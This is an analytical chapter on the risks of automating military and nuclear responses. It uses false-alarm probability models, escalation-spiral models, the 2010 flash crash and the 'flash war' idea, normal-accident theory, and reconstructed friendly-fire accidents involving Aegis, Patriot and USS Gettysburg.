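If the main problem is a shortage of time, a state can try to gain more time before handing the decision to a machine. The options in the table come mainly from Chambers and colleagues and from O'Brien. A *letter of last resort* is a sealed British order that tells a submarine's captain what to do if the government has been destroyed.

| Option | What it buys | What it costs |
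|---|---|---|
| More submarines at sea in a crisis | A reply can wait until after the attack | Leaders must accept being hit first |
| Mobile land-based missiles | An attacker cannot aim at fixed silos | Expensive redesign and political opposition |
| Better missile sensors | Seconds or minutes | Money, for little extra time |
| Closer watch on enemy preparations | An earlier start to deliberation | Other intelligence work, and a risk of misreading exercises |
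| Air-refuelled command aircraft | Hours for a president in flight | Modest, but the aircraft must take off in time |
| Pre-delegation | A reply if leaders are cut off | A commander may start a war by mistake |
| Letters of last resort | A reply if the government is gone | A captain must judge alone that it is |
| Giving up prompt launch | No deadline for silo missiles | Their possible loss, and weaker deterrence |

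Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up prompt launch. They argue that an attacker who knows the president might fire within minutes cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. They also cite a 2010 government review, which warned that taking missiles off alert could tempt an enemy to strike before they were ready again. Critics of prompt launch reply that a decision made in those few minutes could start a war by accident. Survivable forces make this dispute less pressing but do not settle it, because a president who could still retaliate after losing the silos has less reason to use prompt launch, even if the option remains.

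Dispersal also makes ships and air bases less dependent on a fast response. When aircraft are spread over several airfields, they do not all depend on one correct decision within 40 seconds, but they need more crews, fuel and guards. At Pearl Harbor, the Army had parked its aircraft close together because General Short feared sabotage and they were easier to guard that way, but this made them much easier to destroy from the air.

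## Models of how automated response goes wrong

There is little direct evidence of what would happen if two automated forces fought each other, so people who think it would be dangerous rely mainly on models. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it is too early to measure how using AI in nuclear systems affects the risk of war. Models can still show how a disaster could happen without anyone intending it. The probabilities, growth rates and costs in the models below are illustrations and do not describe any real system.

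### False alarms about rare events

Suppose a warning system checks for a nuclear attack once a day, and the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 in 3,700.

Over 10,000 years, the system would make 3.65 million checks and give about 3,650 false alarms. On average there would be one real attack in that time, so even if the system caught it, nearly every alarm would be false.

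Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. It multiplies the chance of an alarm during an attack by the chance of an attack that day, and divides the result by the total chance of an alarm:

(0.99 × 0.000000274) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000000274 + 0.001 × 0.999999726) ≈ 0.00027

For an alarm to have a 50% chance of being real, the system could give only about one false alarm in 10,000 years. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching the system run. The detection rate is also hard to check. Horowitz points out that there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated ones.

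The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor of a different kind, such as a radar to check a satellite. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. An alarm from both is real about 21 per cent of the time, and with a third independent sensor, an alarm from all three is real more than 99 per cent of the time. However, requiring two sensors to agree doubles the share of attacks missed, from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

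These gains depend on the sensors failing independently. Two sensors may share software, a power supply or a communications link. In 1980, a single faulty chip sent false warnings of a Soviet attack to several American command posts. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that affects both, the chance that a joint alarm is real falls from 21 per cent to about 0.26 per cent. If all the false alarms come from shared faults, the second sensor adds nothing. An enemy or a third party could create the same problem deliberately by feeding false data to both sensors.

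A crisis changes the result even if the equipment stays the same. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 a day, one alarm from one sensor is right about half the time. But a crisis also brings more exercises, aircraft and jamming, which probably make false alarms more common. If false alarms become ten times as common, the alarm is right only 9 per cent of the time.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
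|---|---|
| Peacetime, one sensor | About 1 in 3,700 |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors agree | 21 per cent |
| Peacetime, two sensors agree but share a tenth of their false alarms | About 1 in 380 |
| Crisis, one sensor | 50 per cent |
| Crisis, one sensor, ten times as many false alarms | 9 per cent |

Someone therefore has to tell an automatic system how likely an attack is before the alarm sounds, a political judgement that may change from day to day. People can also use evidence that the sensors do not collect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dealt with a warning of five American missiles in 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new, and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Scharre doubts that an automated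 system would have taken either point into account. Designers could program in both points, but only if they thought of them beforehand.

The model is much less worrying when applied to interception. In the earlier example of a missile that could kill 1,000 people, firing an interceptor saved lives on average if the chance of a real missile was above about 1 per cent. A 21 per cent chance easily justifies firing an interceptor, but is far too low to justify a counterstrike. In a war, a battery may also face real missiles every night, so a much larger share of its alarms would be true.

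### When each side answers the other

Automated forces could also cause a disaster even when all their sensors work. Suppose two of them face each other, and each answers an attack with *k* times the force actually used against it. The *n*th response is then *k* to the power of *n* times as large as the first act. If *k* is 1.2, the sixtieth response is about 56,000 times as large as the first act. If *k* is 0.9, the sixtieth response is less than a five-hundredth of the first act, and the total force used by both sides never exceeds ten times that act.

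Neither side has to be aggressive for *k* to exceed 1. A force that tries to respond in exact proportion but overestimates every attack by 20 per cent has a *k* of 1.2. This is one way inadvertent escalation could happen, with each side convinced it is only replying in kind.

Faster exchanges make escalation harder to stop, although a given number of exchanges multiplies the first act by the same amount at any speed. Suppose each response is 20% stronger than the act it answers (*k* = 1.2), and leaders need an hour to notice what is happening and order their forces to respond less strongly. If an exchange takes a day, they can act before the second one. If it takes ten minutes, the violence triples in that hour, and if it takes one minute, it grows about 56,000-fold. When *k* is below 1, each response is weaker than the last, and speed makes the fighting die out sooner.

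If the two sides follow different rules, a spiral can continue only when the product of their multipliers is greater than 1. If one side answers with 1.2 times the force used against it and the other with 0.8 times, the product is 0.96 and the spiral dies out. If the second side instead answers with 0.9 times, the product is 1.08 and the spiral continues. One country can therefore prevent a spiral by itself, but its restraint may have to outweigh its rival's aggression.

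Pure interception has a *k* of zero because it sends nothing back at the attacker. It can start a spiral only by hitting something it shouldn't, such as an aircraft. But some existing defensive systems can automatically target the source of incoming fire, as Altmann and Sauer note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), and these have a *k* above zero.

The model leaves out a lot, including limits on supply and the time weapons take to arrive. No army has 56,000 times as many weapons as it used in its first shot, so real growth would slow as stocks ran out. Sixty exchanges of intercontinental missiles, at half an hour each, would last 30 hours however fast the computers were. The model fits jamming and cyber attacks best, because software can launch an attack and answer it in moments. It fits short-range drones somewhat less well.

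*k* could also rise for political reasons. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. One violation sets off a counterattack that crosses another line, and leaders who want to reverse the process fear looking weak. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this is. Slower machines would not remove the danger it describes, because the leaders would hesitate even if they had time to intervene.

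### The flash crash of 2010

Flash crashes in financial markets are the best-known real case of machines responding to each other so fast that the people supervising them can hardly react. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes them as feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes part of its input and either amplifies or dampens its behaviour. The report notes that slower feedback loops can lead to wars, citing Lewis Fry Richardson's mathematical models of arms races.

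According to the official investigation, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010. E-mini contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. A program handled the sale, with instructions to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

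That rule made the program try to sell more as trading volume rose. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If other machines then traded the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, it would try to sell 18,000, although no new buyer had appeared. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that between 2.32 and 2.45 long-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

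By 2.45 and 28 seconds, buyers' waiting orders had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. When the market reopened with an auction, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

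Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the five-second pause, and between 2.40 and 3.00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels. By 3.08 most prices had returned to sensible levels. An official advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if big news was moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

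Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In an earlier version of the study, dated May 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders, whom people often blame for the crash, had not caused it but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Together, the fast and slow firms that act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

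On 6 May, the fast traders' programs did roughly what they had done on the three days before. Someone who tested each program separately, on ordinary days, might have found nothing wrong, which should worry a military tester more than a malfunction would.

### From flash crash to flash war

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a *flash war*, in which an error sets off a spiral of automated attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to stop. It compares this to the 2010 flash crash, but notes that the stock market recovered quickly, whereas the damage from a flash war could be catastrophic.

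Scharre thinks the main difference between markets and war is that markets have circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move too fast, and war has no equivalent. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* explains that circuit breakers are hard to copy because nobody controls both sides of a battle, whereas a stock exchange controls its market and can stop all its traders at once. The essay proposes a treaty under which every country would build a breaker into its weapons. If a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts, rose rapidly, all sides' systems would pause or scale back their attacks but continue surveillance.

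A breaker of this kind would be very difficult to enforce. Each side would have to trust the other's software and agree on the measurements during a fight, and the winning side would have a reason to cheat. The essay acknowledges that an aggressor might also take ground slowly enough to avoid triggering the breaker. In terms of the model, though, one country can gain part of the benefit alone by limiting how many times its weapons may strike back before a person renews their permission. That would end an accidental spiral with a rival whose machines only respond to attacks. The limit would be a greater disadvantage against an enemy who attacked on purpose.

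War also differs from trading in ways that make a flash war less likely. Trading firms let their machines trade all day because that is how they make money, while most armed forces at peace have no reason to let a machine attack anyone. Horowitz argues that leaders want to control escalation and armed forces want weapons that work, so both have strong reasons not to hand over decisions completely. In an earlier article, "When Speed Kills", he considered whether fast autonomous weapons would tempt countries to strike first. According to Grauer's (2020) summary in *Article Review 137*, Horowitz's answer was that speed could create that temptation, but commanders may hold back because they doubt their own weapons and do not know how the enemy has programmed its machines to respond.

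Doubt about automated systems restrains their use, but that doubt could fade. Horowitz expects many technologies to go through an early period when people overestimate how well they work, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. Later, people may distrust a system that has become reliable. If that is right, the risk of a flash war could be highest soon after armed forces first become enthusiastic about automated weapons.

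Grauer also describes Caitlin Talmadge's study of Cold War technologies, which found that new weapons rarely created pressure to escalate by themselves and more often accelerated pressures that already existed for political or military reasons. This is some of the best historical evidence against the idea that fast machines could start a war on their own, but it is less reassuring about a crisis, when those pressures already exist.

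Keeping people in the loop may not prevent a flash war. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China fight a limited nuclear war although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons. One plausible reason, given by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, is that a commander with only minutes to judge a reported invasion may approve whatever the software recommends. In that case, the approval slows the escalation slightly but does not reverse it.

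The comparison with finance is too optimistic in one respect. Trading firms can learn from millions of small interactions because their programs trade against competitors' every day, whereas armed forces rarely encounter a rival's real systems before a war. Scharre points out that even weapons that perform well in tests may interact unpredictably with the enemy's.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

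A real defence network has thousands of parts, whereas the spiral model treats each side as one machine with one rule. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are *complex*, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see at the time. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

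The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and a system of 1,000 parts has 499,500, not counting failures that involve three parts at once. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. If the parts are loosely coupled, people can fix unexpected problems as they come up. The five-second pause in Chicago worked by briefly loosening the coupling, and requiring an officer to approve each shot does the same for an air defence battery.

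Perrow thought these two properties call for opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs fixed rules and central control, because there is no time to discuss what to do. In a complex system, the people on the spot need the freedom to work out what is going wrong. An organisation running a system that is both complex and tightly coupled cannot fully satisfy either need. Automating the response makes this worse, because it tightens the coupling and removes some of the people who might have noticed the problem.

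Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. In their account, leaders put safety first, people and equipment back each other up, and crews practise constantly. Junior staff can act on what they see; even a low-ranking sailor can stop a landing on a carrier.

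Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war or explosion. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better than the high-reliability theory. Some safety measures had caused trouble, and organisations had often hidden or explained away their mistakes instead of learning from them.

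In one of Sagan's cases, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. No designer would have thought to test how an intruder at one base could affect fighters at another, but the link between the bases spread the false alarm in moments.

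Supporters of either theory can cite a case like this, either as evidence that strange combinations of faults do occur or as evidence that an alert officer caught the mistake. Knowing how many close calls ended because a safeguard worked as planned, and how many ended by luck, would be more informative. Luck played a part in enough of Sagan's cases to make the absence of an accidental war weak evidence of safety. But he looked specifically for close calls, so his cases leave out many days on which everything worked.

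The conditions for high reliability are easier to meet in interception than in retaliation. A carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and learns from small errors, and an air defence crew in a long war gets similar practice. No crew can practise answering a real nuclear attack, and an organisation cannot learn by trial and error if its first error could destroy it. Horowitz is right that armed forces test nuclear systems strictly, but he accepts that elaborate safeguards can make accidents more likely. Jeffrey Ding offers another explanation besides Perrow's theory, tracing some accidents with automated weapons to the way armed forces buy and develop software.

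### Striking first out of fear

Two countries may go to war by mistake even if their machines never fail and they can stop any spiral of escalation. The reason is what Thomas Schelling called the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows the other has the same fear.

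Fast automated weapons can increase this fear. Suppose a country loses 100 units if the enemy strikes first, 80 if the country strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. Striking first is better only if the chance of an enemy attack is above 80 per cent. If fast automated weapons could destroy much of the enemy's force before it reacted, and so cut the loss from striking first to 40, striking first would be better at any chance above 40 per cent. The enemy can do the same calculation, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first itself.

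Insecure countries may be the most likely to automate and the most dangerous when they do. Horowitz argues that a government confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack has little reason to take risks with AI. But he warns that better surveillance of submarines and mobile missiles may make a country that fears losing them want to use them early. Grauer summarises a related argument by Jacquelyn Schneider that a force which depends on a centralised computer network gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. The enemy wants to destroy the network, and its owner wants to use the force before that happens. By that argument, an automated defence run from one headquarters would be more dangerous in a crisis than one that could keep working after losing any single part.

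Automation could also reduce this fear. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that autonomous systems might lengthen the time for decisions as well as shorten it. If software let American warning teams report two minutes sooner with the same confidence, the president would have about nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. The gain would be lost if the faster warning were less accurate, or if officials responded by launching sooner.

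Good automated interception might help even more, because a country that can survive a first strike can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Suppose interceptors cut a country's loss from being struck first from 100 to 50, while its loss from striking first stays at 40. The chance of attack above which striking first is the better choice then goes back up from 40 per cent to 80 per cent.

But the same interceptors might also protect a country that attacks. If it struck first and destroyed most of the enemy's missiles, its interceptors would have only a few left to stop, and its loss from striking first might fall from 40 to 10. Striking first would then be the better choice at any chance above 20 per cent, which is worse than having no interceptors. Altmann and Sauer recall that missile defence looked destabilising during the Cold War and that fear of accidental war helped persuade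 the superpowers to limit it.

The effect therefore depends on what the interceptors protect. Automatic guns on a warship or around an airfield help forces survive a surprise attack, but do very little to protect their country from retaliation. A shield over a whole country would save many more lives if the enemy attacked, but it would also give the enemy more reason to fear that the shielded country would strike first.

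## Accident reports from automated air defence

Armed forces have used automated air defences in combat for decades, and investigators have reconstructed several of the accidents. All of these involved interception, which looks safer than retaliation in the models. In most of the mistaken shots, a person gave an order after reading a machine's output.

### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft and radioed warnings to it, but they did not expect an attack from Iraq, which the United States did not regard as an enemy. The Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. Navy investigators blamed the captain and the officers on watch.

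The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error less than 14 months later. On 3 July 1988 the ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats had attacked merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that classifies aircraft and matches weapons to targets. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, according to Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

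The Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but that the crew had reported it descending towards them. Investigators mainly blamed human error under stress, and thought that crew members who expected an Iranian attack had unconsciously misread the evidence against one.

Ding describes other possible causes of the crew's error. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch paper. They may also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. Captain Kristen Dotterway's reconstruction suggests that Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and matched the old number to a Navy plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked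 up the old number would then have seen a descending aircraft.

The Phalanx might have protected the Stark if the crew had switched it to automatic. But a general rule of firing sooner would make accidents like that of the Vincennes more likely. A clearer display could have helped the Vincennes's crew recognise the airliner without making them slower to respond to a real attack.

### Patriot in Iraq

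The U.S. Army's Patriot system has made both kinds of error. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software had grown while the computer ran continuously. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer that long without restarting it.

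In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the problem was false alarms. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence reports in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) that, as the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the soldiers' screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They checked it with *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. They got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

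The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could send the encrypted IFF query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the Patriots' locations.

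The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, covering every type in the world. The board thought the definition should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. In effect, it wanted the alarm criteria to account for how likely such an attack was.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who led its study of these accidents, gives them less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two estimates may be measured from different moments, but the difference matters because the crew could have learned to wait if they had a minute, but with ten seconds they needed a better classification from the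 computer.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew.

A day or two after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot locked its radar on an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, injuring nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) explains that the soldiers had left the battery on automatic so that they could take cover. Nobody was at the controls to correct the radar when it identified the F-16 as hostile. The pilot also mistook the battery for an enemy one, and that mistake may have prevented a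 death.

### How a precaution helped to shoot down an F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired, so they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not shoot until someone made a launcher ready. This arrangement was in force on 2 April, when two Navy F/A-18s flew past Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

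One battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made everyone more confident, according to the U.S. Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

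The two reports were probably not independent, although the soldiers treated the second as confirmation. Ding explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track" that looked like a ballistic missile. The two radars may have created the false track together in this way. In the earlier calculation, this kind of shared fault made a second sensor almost worthless.

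Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account of the order to launch. The officer directing the battle said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the order to prepare led to a launch because of a precaution that commanders had introduced to keep a person in the loop.

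Investigators disagreed about how much the soldiers were to blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that the soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this criticism relied on hindsight, and Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

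The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to get permission, so the rule made it much more likely that a battery would fail to stop one. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that a Patriot needed to stop.

### Two engagements in eleven

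American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Hawley calls that share of friendly aircraft, 18 per cent, unacceptable. Ding also counts the F-16, which makes three in 12, or 25 per cent, although the Patriot did not fire in that case.

Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. If each had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes in 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The engagements shared crews, software and procedures, so they were not independent, and even that range may be too narrow.

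The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the 30 days it examined. Patriot therefore shot down a friendly aircraft about once every 20,500 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still shot down only two friendly aircraft, its fratricide rate would have been 0.2 per cent of engagements, but the danger to aircrews would have been the same.

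About 60 Patriot units were in the area, and the Board estimated that a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very small chance of misidentifying one could therefore lead to deaths. The total of 11 also omits some correct decisions not to fire. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

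The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and a probable ninth, but it also found serious faults. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the determination to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was also better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky where friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Board recommended giving operators more control and creating safe return corridors for aircraft.

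### Operators who became supervisors

Hawley thinks the accidents had been likely for years. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would be hostile, whereas Patriot shared its airspace with friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Scuds in 1991, and its apparent success made the Army trust it too much.

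As a result, the soldiers went from operating the weapon themselves to mostly supervising a computer that operated it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argue in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that supervisors lose track of what is happening around them and forget skills they rarely use. They may also have to take over when the situation is most confusing. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the laboratory to study the accidents, described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

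The Army did not train its crews for this new job. After 1991 it gave them less training and used less experienced people. The Army board that investigated the accidents said courses emphasised "rote drills", and thought Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Ministry of Defence also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

This is a clear case of doctrine lagging behind an automated weapon. Patriot had changed gradually over about 25 years, and no single upgrade forced the Army to rethink the role of its crews. Hawley also reports an administrative obstacle: the Army's independent evaluator could require a plan to correct equipment faults found in operational tests, but when a test found a fault in training or doctrine, it could only tell the responsible command, which did not have to reply.

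Hawley has spent his career on human factors, so he has a professional interest in blaming their neglect. But he made the argument before the accidents, in a 1992 paper warning about Patriot's automatic mode. One of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley himself says only that researchers can predict the kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how often.

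The Army has since added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. However, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003 too often in the operational test of new software in 2006. Hawley doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably even with good training, though he would still use automatic mode against a mass missile attack.

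### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Truman's aircraft had attacked the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs what happened from the Navy's investigation.

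The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning the attack, and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Commanders then reassigned some of the attacking jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. As the jets came back to land, sailors on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft were already aboard the carrier.

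The cruiser's IFF was also faulty, and the people on duty did not know it. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fight the ship, while the jets were returning. The jets appeared on the centre's screens as unknown contacts, although other information should have shown that they were friendly. The crew then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

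Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two Super Hornets. The two crew members in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second crew switched on their afterburners and got ready to eject, but the missile's motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

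Someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A faster order would probably have come too late for the first jet, and only an order within about a minute could have saved the second. The delay mattered more for the third jet and any other aircraft still in the air. It also shows that a veto may be of little use during an engagement, even when those who hold it have been told that something is wrong.

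The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Navy investigators accepted that faulty equipment and earlier decisions had limited what he knew, but still concluded that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group as causes, but leaves out the equipment. Yet officers told reporters that the IFF software problem extended well beyond the Gettysburg's class of ship, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the accident.

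### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Pilots can also shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake, without an automated battery being involved. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*).

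A former pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. The pilot added that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a fighter pilot who gets no friendly signal should then identify the other aircraft by eye. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Kuwaiti forces were tense at the time.

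This was an early suspicion rather than an investigator's finding. If it is correct, human pilots shot down more friendly aircraft in one episode than Patriot did in the whole invasion of Iraq. The pilots could also fly closer and look, which a Patriot crew cannot do.

### Decisions made before the weapon existed

Ding argues that many such accidents begin years earlier, in the way armed forces buy software. Under the usual *waterfall* method, officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds to them, and crews try the system only near the end. By then basic changes cost too much. The system may therefore reach crews with confusing displays, known but uncorrected faults, and weaknesses nobody discovered because the designers did not know how crews would use it.

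Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, asked in the 1970s for the display on Aegis, the system later used on the Vincennes, to show whether altitude was rising or falling. He remembers screaming at his boss about it. The Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page Fogarty report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

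Jaffe's indicator would have helped if the crew had compared altitudes incorrectly. But if Dotterway is right that they were looking at another aircraft's data, the indicator would have shown that aircraft descending and reinforced their mistake. Ding can reply that Aegis should have warned them when it changed a track number, which is also a question of design. But this reply makes the design explanation harder to refute, because almost any mistake at a screen suggests some feature that might have prevented it.

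| Accident | What better software might have changed | What it would have left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Altitude display, warning of a changed track number | Stress, and the expectation of an attack |
| Tornado | Overly broad definition of a missile | Failed transponder, missing codes and radio links |
| F-16 | Misidentification of the jet | Crew's decision to leave the battery on automatic |
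| F/A-18 | Ghost track, launchers that fired once ready | An ambiguous order |
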